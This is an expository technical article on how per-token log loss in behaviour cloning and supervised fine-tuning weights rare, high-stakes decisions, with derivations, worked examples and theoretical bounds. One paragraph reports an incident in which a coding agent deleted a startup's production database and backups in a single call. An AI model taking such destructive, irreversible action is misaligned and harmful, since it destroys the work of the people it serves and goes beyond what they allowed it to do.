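# Per-token log loss and rare, high-stakes decisions

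## Log loss, imitation and the stakes of a decision

Log loss, or cross-entropy, is the usual objective for training a model to imitate. At each step in a record of what someone did, the model gives a probability to every action that could come next. Its loss at that step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that came next, and training lowers the average loss over all steps. Developers train language models on text this way, and engineers use the same method to teach driving and robot control from recorded behaviour.

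Average log loss gives every step the same weight, however much depends on it. A model with a low average loss could therefore still be poor at the few decisions that matter most, and researchers disagree about how often this happens and what to do about it.

### Policies, demonstrators and fine-tuning

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The context is everything a model conditions on when it chooses its next action, such as the preceding text for a language model or the state of the road and the vehicle for a self-driving car. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each context, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) makes this correspondence exact. The state is the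 prompt plus the tokens so far, and an action appends one token to produce the next state.

The demonstrator is the person or system whose behaviour the model copies. In behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, the model learns a policy by predicting the demonstrator's action in each recorded context. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the learner a set of recorded runs, each a list of contexts and actions without rewards. They still judge the learned policy by how far its expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's. They allow any demonstrator, good or bad.

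Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to a pretrained language model. Developers collect prompts with example responses worth copying, and train the model to give the tokens of those responses a higher probability. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens SFT to behaviour cloning because neither method uses an explicit reward signal. SFT is widely used, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists instruction tuning, adaptation to specialist domains and safety tuning among its uses. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), imitation can teach whatever someone can demonstrate, but not what people can judge but not demonstrate.

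### What the loss adds up

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated response, and $c_t$ for the context at step $t$, which is the prompt followed by the first $t-1$ tokens of the response. A policy $\pi$ gives the whole response a probability equal to the product of its step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log \pi(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid c_t).$$

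Dividing by $T$ gives the average log loss. If a model assigns the three tokens of a short reply probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, the three terms (in natural logarithms) are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.010, and their average is 0.27.

One recorded response is a single draw from the many that the demonstrator might have produced, so the quantity that matters is the expected loss. Let $\pi^*$ be the demonstrator's policy. In a fixed context $c$ the expected loss is $-\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid c)\log \pi(a\mid c)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid c)\log \pi^*(a\mid c)$ splits it in two:

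$$\underbrace{-\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid c)\log \pi^*(a\mid c)}_{\text{entropy } H(c)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid c)\log \frac{\pi^*(a\mid c)}{\pi(a\mid c)}}_{\text{excess loss } \mathrm{KL}(c)}.$$

The entropy measures how spread out the demonstrator's choices are. It does not depend on the model, so training cannot reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the model's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. This makes log loss a proper scoring rule, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines as a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

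Now let $d^*(c)$ be the share of all steps at which the demonstrator is in context $c$. The expected log loss over the whole record is

$$L(\pi) = \sum_c d^*(c)\,H(c) \;+\; \sum_c d^*(c)\,\mathrm{KL}(c).$$

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses the same identity for whole sequences. Minimising expected log loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over complete sequences and the model's, and the chain rule for KL splits that divergence into a sum over steps. Each step's term is averaged over the contexts the demonstrator produces, so contexts that only the model would reach carry no weight.

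A context's contribution to the excess loss depends only on how often the context occurs and how badly the model's probabilities fit there, not on the consequences of the actions. If a harmless choice in one context and a ruinous choice in another swapped consequences, but the demonstrator acted as before, every model's loss would stay the same. Consequences affect the data only through the demonstrator's choices. A careful demonstrator avoids ruinous actions and the model copies the avoidance, but the loss puts no extra weight on copying these careful choices accurately.

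Suppose an assistant writes commands for a system administrator, and each command counts as one action. Out of every 10,000 commands, 9,999 are routine and one determines whether a backup is kept or deleted. In the routine cases, the demonstrator uses two interchangeable ways of listing a directory equally often, while the model uses one 60% of the time and the other 40%. This adds 0.0204 of excess loss per command. In the backup case, the demonstrator always keeps the backup and the model keeps it with probability 0.9, which adds 0.105. Weighted by frequency, the harmless difference in listing directories contributes about 1,900 times as much excess loss as the 10% chance of deleting the backup.

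Real text makes the imbalance worse, because the average counts tokens and a decision may take up only one or two of them. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, measured this on questions about housing law, where each training response contains an answer, a citation to the statute and some connecting prose. Citation strings received 81% of the weight in the loss, while the answers, which the training was meant to teach, received 5%. Shares of the loss itself can differ from these shares of weight, because a citation token that the model already predicts well adds little loss. The weights still determine how much an answer's loss counts relative to that of the text around it.

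### Where the correction is strongest

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, and the gradient has a simple form. For each possible token $a$ the model computes a raw score $z_a$, the logit, and then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. The loss on an observed token $y$ is therefore $-z_y + \log \sum_b e^{z_b}$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a\mid c) - \mathbb{1}[a=y],$$

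the predicted probability minus one for the observed token, and the predicted probability alone for every other token. If the model gave the observed token a probability of 0.99, the upward push on its logit is 0.01. If the model gave it 0.05, the push is 0.95.

Log loss corrects the model most strongly on tokens it found unlikely, but a token can be unlikely for quite different reasons. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, the model is uncertain and the demonstration supplies new information. In the second, the model confidently prefers a sound alternative, and the demonstration is noisy or merely phrased differently. SFT corrects the model equally strongly in both cases. An unusual choice of wording can cause a larger update than a consequential word to which the model already gives a moderate probability.

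*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) goes further and argues that the gradient pushes every observed token towards probability one, collapsing the distribution at every position. This is true of a single example that the model sees repeatedly, but not of the expected gradient. The gradient in a context, averaged over the demonstrator's choices, is $\pi(a\mid c)-\pi^*(a\mid c)$, which vanishes once the model's probabilities match the demonstrator's, even if those are spread over several choices. Averaged over the whole record, that difference is also multiplied by the context's frequency, $d^*(c)$. A context that occurs once in 10,000 steps may produce a large correction when it comes up, but until it comes up again, training on all the other contexts keeps changing the parameters they share with it.

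### The stakes of a decision

To speak of consequences exactly one needs a measure of outcomes, which the training data do not contain. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a standard one. Let $Q^\pi(c,a)$ be the expected final outcome if the actor takes action $a$ in context $c$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. The stakes of a decision are how far this expected outcome differs between the available actions, most simply

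$$\max_a Q^\pi(c,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(c,a).$$

Suppose the assistant's backup is the only copy of the customer records, a database migration is about to run, and one migration in ten destroys the data. If the outcome is 1 when the records survive and 0 when they do not, keeping the backup has an expected outcome of 1 and deleting it has an expected outcome of 0.9. The stakes are therefore 0.1, even though nine deletions in ten would do no harm. The choice between two ways of listing a directory has stakes of zero. Word choices also differ in their stakes, though on a smaller scale. In an example from the 2025 paper on critical tokens, a worked solution still reaches the right answer when "determine" replaces "calculate", but reaches a wrong one when "break" replaces "consider".

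Other definitions are in use, and they can disagree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) credits the best-minus-worst definition to Amir and Amir. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues instead subtract the average value of all actions from the value of the best one, so a state is critical when acting at random would do much worse than acting well. In their example, small changes of speed or direction make no difference to a car on a highway with no other vehicles nearby, but the car must slow down when the vehicle in front brakes hard.

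Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much the expected return varies across actions. They note that a driver on an empty road could always swerve into a wall, so a best-minus-worst definition would assign high stakes to nearly every moment of driving. They therefore weight each action by the probability that the policy takes it. When judging imitation, the model's own probabilities are the ones that show the danger, because the demonstrator may never swerve, while an imperfect copy may swerve now and then. The stakes also depend on who acts afterwards. Spielberg and Azaria remark that a chance at a three-point shot is less critical for a novice basketball player than for a professional, because the novice will probably miss anyway.

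A real incident resembles the backup example. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in a single call to the company's cloud provider. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch during a routine task, that the provider's interface did not require confirmation, and that a three-month-old backup survived. The account comes mainly from PocketOS's founder. The incident shows that one short command among many ordinary ones can do serious damage. It is not evidence about log loss, because neither report traces the agent's choice to its training, and developers commonly follow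 SFT with reinforcement learning, as Li and colleagues describe.

### When stakes can matter at all

If the model matched the demonstrator in every context that the demonstrator reaches, every KL term would be zero. The model would then produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, and so have the same expected outcome on any measure. There would be no imitation errors to weight by their stakes. The model would still copy the demonstrator's own mistakes, so if an administrator deletes one vital backup in a hundred, a perfect copy would too. The dispute over log loss and rare decisions depends on the match being imperfect, as it is in practice because data, capacity and training time are limited.

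Xu and colleagues separate the first two limits. For a model that minimises log loss on $n$ independent sequences, they bound the total excess loss by roughly the excess loss of the best model in the class plus an estimation error proportional to the sequence length divided by $n$. The bound assumes that every model in the class gives each action at least a fixed fraction of the probability the demonstrator gives it. It limits only the total error over all contexts, not how that error is distributed among them.

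Limited data affects rare decisions most. A decision that comes up once in 10,000 commands has a 61% chance of not appearing at all in a training set of 5,000. Rohatgi and colleagues' examples of limited capacity are a model too small to represent all the text on the internet, a weak model trained to copy a strong one, and a policy that responds only to the current state when the demonstrator used the whole history. Training time is also limited, so developers stop after a finite number of updates, when the model fits some contexts better than others.

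When the model cannot fit every case, the frequency of each case determines which errors minimise log loss. Suppose that the assistant cannot tell a lone backup from a temporary file, and so must delete both with the same probability $p$. In 999 cases of 1,000 the file is temporary and the demonstrator deletes it; in the other it is the backup and the demonstrator keeps it. The expected loss is $-0.999\log p - 0.001\log(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p=0.999$. The average loss there is only 0.008, but the assistant deletes the file in 999 of every 1,000 cases where it is the backup. More data of the same kind would not change this. If leaving a temporary file in place does 1 unit of harm and losing the backup does 10,000, the policy with the lowest log loss does about 9,991 units of expected harm per thousand decisions, against 999 for a policy that never deletes anything.

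## What a rare mistake costs in log loss and in outcomes

Suppose an assistant works in episodes of 1,000 tokens. In 99 episodes out of 100, nothing the assistant writes affects the outcome. The other contains a single critical step, where the safe action does no harm and the wrong action does 1,000 units of harm. The demonstrator always takes the safe action and writes the routine tokens the same way every time, so the entropy is zero in every context and all of a model's log loss is excess loss.

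Model A gives the safe action a probability of 0.9 at the critical step and copies everything else perfectly. Its excess log loss per episode is $0.01 \times -\ln 0.9$, or about 0.00105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Its mistakes lose an average of $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = 1$ unit per episode.

Model B always takes the safe action, but it assigns a probability of 0.999 rather than 1 to each routine token the demonstrator wrote. It sometimes writes a harmless variant instead, then carries on normally. Each routine token adds 0.001 nats to B's log loss, or about 1 nat per episode, but B never loses anything in outcomes. B's log loss is about 950 times A's.

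A could make far worse decisions and still have a lower log loss than B. If it took the safe action only 1% of the time, it would lose 9.9 units per episode, but its excess log loss would be 0.046 nats, less than a twentieth of B's. The two losses would be equal only if A gave the safe action a probability of about $e^{-100}$.

A model that predicted routine tokens as well as A and the critical step as well as B would rank best on both measures, so the conflict between A and B matters only when such a model is unattainable.

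### The exact gap in outcomes

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected outcome of an episode in which policy $\pi$ acts throughout, with harms counted as negative, and let the horizon $T$ be the number of steps. To compare the demonstrator $\pi^*$ with a model $\pi$, we can have the demonstrator act for the first $t$ steps and the model for the rest. The expected outcome is $J(\pi)$ when $t=0$ and $J(\pi^*)$ when $t=T$. Raising $t$ by one replaces the model with the demonstrator at a single step, in a context that the demonstrator has reached. The model acts afterwards either way.

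If the model acts at that step, the expected outcome is $V^\pi(c) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid c)\,Q^\pi(c,a)$. If the demonstrator takes action $a$ there, it is $Q^\pi(c,a)$. The difference is the advantage $A^\pi(c,a) = Q^\pi(c,a) - V^\pi(c)$, and adding up the changes gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{c_t, a_t \sim \pi^*}\big[A^\pi(c_t,a_t)\big].$$

This is the performance difference lemma. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves it for discounted rewards, and the lecture note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives the version for fixed-length episodes.

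Written in terms of the two policies' probabilities, the outcome gap has the same layout as the excess loss over an episode, $K$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim \pi^*}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi^*(a\mid c_t) - \pi(a\mid c_t)\big)\,Q^\pi(c_t,a)\Big], \qquad K = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{c_t \sim \pi^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(c_t)\big].$$

Log loss and expected outcome both weight each context by how often it occurs, so a context that occurs in one episode in 100 gets a weight of one hundredth in both. Rarity alone therefore doesn't make the two differ. Kakade and Langford object to expected outcome as a training objective because it barely responds to improvements in unlikely states, even though a near-optimal policy may require those improvements.

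The sums differ in the term inside the brackets. In the outcome sum, that term is at most the stakes of the decision multiplied by the total variation distance between the two policies in that context, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. At A's critical step, the distance is 0.1 and the stakes are 1,000. The model's average outcome there is −100 and the safe action's is 0, so the safe action has an advantage of 100. Multiplying this by the frequency of 0.01 gives the 1 unit lost. All of A's other advantages and all of B's are zero.

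The lemma also shows how log loss can miss later harm. $Q^\pi$ assumes that the model acts after the step in question, possibly in contexts that the demonstrator never reaches. Those contexts have no weight in the loss, but the model's behaviour in them affects the value of every departure that leads there.

### A bound from the total excess loss

Using the lemma requires $Q^\pi$, which imitation data do not contain. Without it, one can still bound the outcome gap if the outcomes of all episodes lie within a range of width $R$. Let $P^*$ and $P^\pi$ be the probabilities that the demonstrator and the model give to complete episodes. In the worst case, every episode that the demonstrator produces more often than the model has the best possible outcome, and every other episode has the worst. The gap is then $R$ times the total variation distance between $P^*$ and $P^\pi$. Pinsker's inequality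 limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, and the KL divergence between whole episodes is the sum of the divergences at each step, $K$. So

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; R\,\sqrt{K/2}.$$

With $R = 1{,}000$, the bound is about 23 units for A and 707 for B, while the true losses are 1 and 0. For a fixed $R$, the bound depends only on $K$, so it always ranks models by log loss. It also requires a finite range, so it gives no limit for unbounded heavy-tailed outcomes.

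The square root is necessary for some demonstrators, even though it looks wasteful for A. Suppose each episode contains one choice between two suppliers whose outcomes differ by 1,000 units, and the demonstrator picks each half the time. A model that picks the worse supplier 52.2% of the time has an excess loss of about 0.001 nats, slightly less than A's, but it loses an average of 22 units per episode relative to the demonstrator, which equals the bound. When the demonstrator is undecided, a shift in probability that barely changes log loss can change the outcome substantially.

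### When the demonstrator never varies

If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same context, the square root disappears. Let $q$ be the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the demonstrator's actions in one of the demonstrator's episodes. The excess loss over the episode is the average of $-\ln q$. The chance that the model gets through an episode without once departing from the demonstrator is the average of $q$, because the environment treats the two identically for as long as their actions agree. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of $q$ is at least $e^{-K}$, and therefore

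$$\Pr(\text{the model departs at least once}) \;\le\; 1 - e^{-K} \;\le\; K.$$

An episode without a departure has the same outcome whoever acts, and an episode with one is worse by at most $R$. The outcome gap is therefore at most $R$ times the chance of a departure, which is itself at most $K$, so the gap is at most $RK$. For A, this bound is 1.05 units, close to the true loss of 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
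|---|---|---|
| Excess loss per episode | 0.00105 nats | 1 nat |
| Chance of departing at least once | 0.1% | 63% |
| Bound $R\sqrt{K/2}$ | 23 units | 707 units |
| Bound $R(1-e^{-K})$, demonstrator never varies | 1.05 units | 632 units |
| Expected loss | 1 unit | 0 units |

The bound of 632 for B is far too high because it treats every departure as the worst one possible. Its estimate of how often B departs is accurate, since B does depart in 63% of its episodes. Over 1,000 tokens, an excess loss of only 0.001 nats per token is enough to make the guarantee nearly useless.

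Knowing which step is critical would tighten the bound considerably. Suppose the entire excess loss $K$ fell on that step, which is the worst way to distribute it. The model would then give the safe action a probability of $e^{-100K}$ there and lose an average of $10(1-e^{-100K})$ units per episode. This gives 1 unit for A, which is what it actually loses, and 10 units for B, which is the most any model can lose in this task because the critical step comes up in only one episode in 100.

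By the same formula, the total log loss can guarantee a loss of at most 1 unit by itself only if the excess log loss averages no more than about a millionth of a nat per token. An excess that small would be hard to measure on real text, where many continuations are acceptable. Log loss on a test set includes the demonstrator's entropy, which nobody knows that precisely.

### Bounds that grow with the square of the horizon

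Earlier theory was more pessimistic about copying from recorded data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's actions change the contexts it meets later, so errors compound and the bound on its excess cost grows with the square of the horizon $T$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result: if each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ on average over the contexts the demonstrator visits, its total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\epsilon$.

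Both factors of $T$ come from the departure argument. The learner has $T$ opportunities to depart, so the chance that it ever departs is at most $T\epsilon$. After departing, it may incur the full cost at each remaining step, up to a total of $T$.

Some tasks behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. If the model's error rate is $\epsilon$ when its inputs are correct, it makes an expected $\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it uses its own output. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 1,000, that is about 284 mistakes, compared with an expected one if every input were correct.

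A mistake does less harm if the demonstrator could recover from it. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately after it. A learner with error rate $\epsilon$ has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon$, if $\epsilon$ is measured on the contexts the learner itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects training data from those contexts. It runs the current policy, asks the demonstrator what to do in each context that comes up, adds the answers to the training set and trains again.

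The quantity $u$ measures stakes by the largest value anywhere in the task. In the two-model example, the critical step sets $u$ to 1,000, so B's harmless errors give $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$ units, which is again the whole range. DAgger changes which contexts enter the training data but gives the learner no information about which of them matter. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) makes the same point about most methods of this kind, which use only the demonstrator's correct actions and no information about how bad the other actions would be.

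### Log loss without the horizon

Foster and colleagues argue that much of the pessimism came from the choice of loss and from how researchers counted rewards. They assume $n$ independent recorded episodes, a total reward of at most $R$, and a class of candidate policies $\Pi$ that contains the demonstrator's. The learner picks the policy in $\Pi$ with the lowest log loss on those episodes.

Their analysis measures closeness by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions over whole episodes,

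$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_\tau \big(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is an episode. This distance never exceeds 2, whereas the KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does. Foster and colleagues contrast their result with an analysis by Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), which is stated in KL divergence and needs a lower bound on the probabilities that the candidate policies give to actions. For a finite class, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

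$$D_H^2(P^{\hat\pi}, P^*) \;\le\; \frac{6\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy. The number of steps does not appear. If the demonstrator never varies, the chance of a departure is at most four times the squared distance, so the outcome gap is at most $4R\,D_H^2$, or $24R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

Whether the gap grows with the horizon depends on how the reward is scaled. If an episode is scored only as pass or fail, $R$ is 1 however long the episode is. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the gap grows linearly with the horizon. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) states the result in this second form. Linear growth is still better than quadratic growth, because the number of steps no longer multiplies the chance of a departure. This improvement depends on the policy applying the same rule at every step, so that each step of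 a recorded episode provides evidence about that rule.

For a policy stored as a lookup table, the error bound scales with the number of contexts if one table serves every step. If each step has its own table, the bound is $T$ times larger, and with $R = T$ it again grows quadratically with $T$. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved in 2020 that methods using only recorded data cannot avoid quadratic growth in that case, and Foster and colleagues regard the two results as consistent. For policies that compute their probabilities from $d$ shared parameters through a softmax, as language models do with far more complicated functions, Foster and colleagues' bound grows only logarithmically with the horizon.

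For the two-model task, with a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 unit only with about 420,000 recorded episodes, of which about 4,200 would contain the critical step. The bound's constants are loose, so a real learner might need far fewer episodes.

The theorem limits only the average outcome, so a learner can satisfy it while always getting a rare decision wrong. Suppose the critical step came up once in a million episodes instead of once in 100. The same 420,000 episodes would have a 66% chance of containing no example of it. A model that then chose wrongly every time would lose an average of 0.001 units per episode, well within the bound. The guarantee is therefore of little use to anyone who cares about the single loss of 1,000 units or who runs the model a billion times.

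For demonstrators that do vary, the square root comes back in a milder form. Foster and colleagues bound the gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 D_H^2} + R\,D_H^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[A^{\pi^*}(c_t,a_t)^2\big].$$

The first term depends on the stakes of the choices the demonstrator makes at random. For the demonstrator who picks between the two suppliers at random, $\sigma^2$ is 250,000. For one who takes the wrong action in 1% of critical steps, it is 99, because those steps are rare and the demonstrator nearly always gets them right. A demonstrator who is occasionally careless therefore weakens the guarantee much less than one who makes important decisions at random.

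### How the theory compares with practice

Foster and colleagues tested whether the outcome gap grows with episode length in two standard simulated tasks: Walker2d, where a two-legged robot must walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They recorded episodes of different lengths from trained neural-network demonstrators and fitted imitators with log loss. With rewards normalised to make episodes of different lengths comparable, the imitators did not fall further behind the demonstrators as episodes got longer.

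This supports the claim about horizons but does not help to choose between A and B. In both tasks reward accumulates throughout the episode, and neither task was designed around one rare step that outweighs the rest. An experiment to decide between A and B would need to vary the stakes of a step while keeping its frequency fixed.

The results seem to conflict with the practical success of DAgger, which Ross and colleagues found to outperform earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. Foster and colleagues reply that such comparisons usually do not separate the benefit of querying the demonstrator from the effect of the loss function. Several of the best-known comparisons used hinge or squared loss instead of log loss. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, interactive learning cannot improve on log-loss cloning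 in the worst case.

Yann LeCun and others have suggested that errors accumulating over a long text are a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. Foster and colleagues' theorem contains no explicit penalty for length when a task gives a single reward at the end. They therefore expect that the accumulation people observe in language models comes from difficulty in fitting the demonstrator, because of the architecture, the data or the optimisation.

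That explanation attributes the problem to how well the model fits the data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, reports that low validation loss (the loss on held-out demonstrations) does not guarantee that a robot completes its task, and recommends running the full task as well. It also warns against blaming supervised learning itself, and notes that policies learned from human demonstrations solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods compared with them could not.

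Actions in robotics are often continuous, which makes the departure argument hard to apply directly. If one policy turns a wheel by 10 degrees and another turns it by 10.001, one departs from the other at every step, even though a passenger would not notice the difference. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* studies when the errors from rounding actions to a finite set before learning stay small over a long episode. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines the limits of the Hellinger guarantee for continuous control. It finds that for policies with Gaussian noise and a fixed number of parameters, the complexity of the class depends only logarithmically on the size of the noise.

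*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) reproduces the horizon-free guarantee for log loss, but argues that on-policy distillation works better when the expert's feedback is noisy. In on-policy distillation, the expert gives feedback on the learner's own output.

### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

The strongest assumption in the horizon-free result is that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates and that training finds the best one. Foster and colleagues also give a version without this assumption, which adds two terms to the bound on the squared Hellinger distance. One is twice the gap between the trained model's log loss per episode and the lowest attainable. A gap of 0.001 nats per token over a 1,000-token episode makes that term 2. The squared distance cannot exceed 2, so the bound then gives no information, even if every remaining error is a harmless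 variation in wording.

The other term measures how far the best available policy is from the demonstrator. For a deterministic demonstrator, it equals $2 \ln \mathbb{E}[1/q]$, where $q$ is the product of probabilities defined earlier. If A were the best policy in the class, this term would add 0.0022, which allows a loss of about 9 units. If B were the best, it would add 2, and the guarantee would again give no useful limit on the loss, even though B never causes one.

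Changing the algorithm helps with some of this. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no candidate matches the demonstrator, methods based on next-token prediction can multiply the error of the best candidate by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the horizon. They see little hope of efficient algorithms that do substantially better in the worst case. If computing time is no object, a different estimator avoids the factor. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states its guarantee, for outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as

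$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H(P^\pi, P^*) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This removes the horizon but still ignores stakes, because the distance covers whole episodes and every departure adds to it. The first term would allow a loss of about 32 units before constants if A were the best candidate, and 887 if B were. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) allows the environment to change between training and use. It measures a policy's misfit as the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator at any point in an episode, taking the larger of the chances before and after the change. This measure also treats a departure in wording the same as one at the critical step.

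## Costs within one decision and weights across decisions

Log loss gives a ruinous command no more weight than a harmless change of wording, but it does account for unequal costs within a single decision. Statisticians have shown that, for yes-or-no forecasts, every proper scoring rule adds up the costs of many simple decisions that someone might base on the forecast.

### A score as a collection of decisions

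Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses the example of Alice, who must decide whether to take an umbrella. If it rains, she loses 1 unit with the umbrella and 4 without it. If it stays dry, she loses 2 with the umbrella and nothing without it. Subtracting the unavoidable loss in each kind of weather leaves a loss of 3 for going without the umbrella in the rain (a miss) and 2 for carrying it on a dry day (a false alarm). Dividing both by their sum, 5, gives 3/5 for the miss and 2/5 for the false alarm.

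If the probability of rain is $\eta$, taking the umbrella has an expected cost of $\frac{2}{5}(1-\eta)$ and leaving it has an expected cost of $\frac{3}{5}\eta$, so Alice should take it when $\eta$ exceeds 2/5. In general, let a false alarm cost $\theta$ and a miss cost $1-\theta$. A false alarm then costs $\theta/(1-\theta)$ times as much as a miss, and acting has the lower expected cost when the probability of the event is above $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.01$, a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, so it is worth acting when the probability is above 1%.

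Dividing by 5 removed the overall size of the losses. Levinstein calls the total $W$ the stakes, but under the best-minus-worst definition the stakes are $W|\eta-\theta|$. Multiplying every loss by 1,000 multiplies both quantities by 1,000 but doesn't change which option is better.

Now suppose Alice relies on a forecast $p$ and does not know which problem she will face. She gives each $\theta$ a weight $\omega(\theta)$ and adds up what the forecast would cost her across all of them:

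$$L(\text{rain}\mid p) = \int_p^1 (1-\theta)\,\omega(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad L(\text{dry}\mid p) = \int_0^p \theta\,\omega(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

If it rains, she incurs a loss on every problem whose threshold was above the forecast, and if it stays dry, on every problem whose threshold was below it.

The expected loss has the derivative $(p-\eta)\,\omega(p)$, which is negative below the true probability $\eta$ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at $p=\eta$. Any positive weight function therefore gives a proper scoring rule. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule also has such a weight function, so choosing a rule means choosing how much weight each ratio of costs gets. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, trace this representation to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, and its most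 general form to Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, point out that two rules with the same weight function are the same rule.

Integrating the derivative gives the excess loss of a forecast:

$$\int_{\min(p,\eta)}^{\max(p,\eta)} |\eta-\theta|\,\omega(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

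The integral runs over the problems whose threshold lies between the forecast and the truth. These are the problems in which the forecast leads to the wrong choice. Each contributes its weight times the stakes of that choice at $W = 1$.

### The weights behind log loss and the Brier score

Log loss charges $-\ln p$ when the event occurs. The derivative of that charge is $-1/p$, while the derivative of the integral for the event is $-(1-p)\,\omega(p)$. Setting them equal gives $\omega(p) = 1/(p(1-p))$. The charge when the event does not occur, $-\ln(1-p)$, leads to the same answer, because $p\,\omega(p)$ must then equal $1/(1-p)$. Log loss therefore gives each cost ratio the weight

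$$\omega(\theta) = \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

The weight is 4 when the two errors cost the same, about 101 when a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, and about 1,001 when it costs 999 times as much. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a uniform weight over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so ratios between 10 and 100 to one count as much in total as ratios between 1 and 10 to one.

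The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The same calculation gives a weight of 2 for every $\theta$. Levinstein describes it as the right score for someone who will have to accept or refuse a bet on the event at a price drawn at random. The two scores differ most for rare events:

| True probability | Forecast | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
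|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.1% | 0.00016 | 0.000081 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0141 | 0.000081 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0362 | 0.000098 |

The first two forecasts are both off by 0.9 percentage points, so the Brier score penalizes them equally. Under log loss, underestimating the rare event's probability is about 87 times worse.

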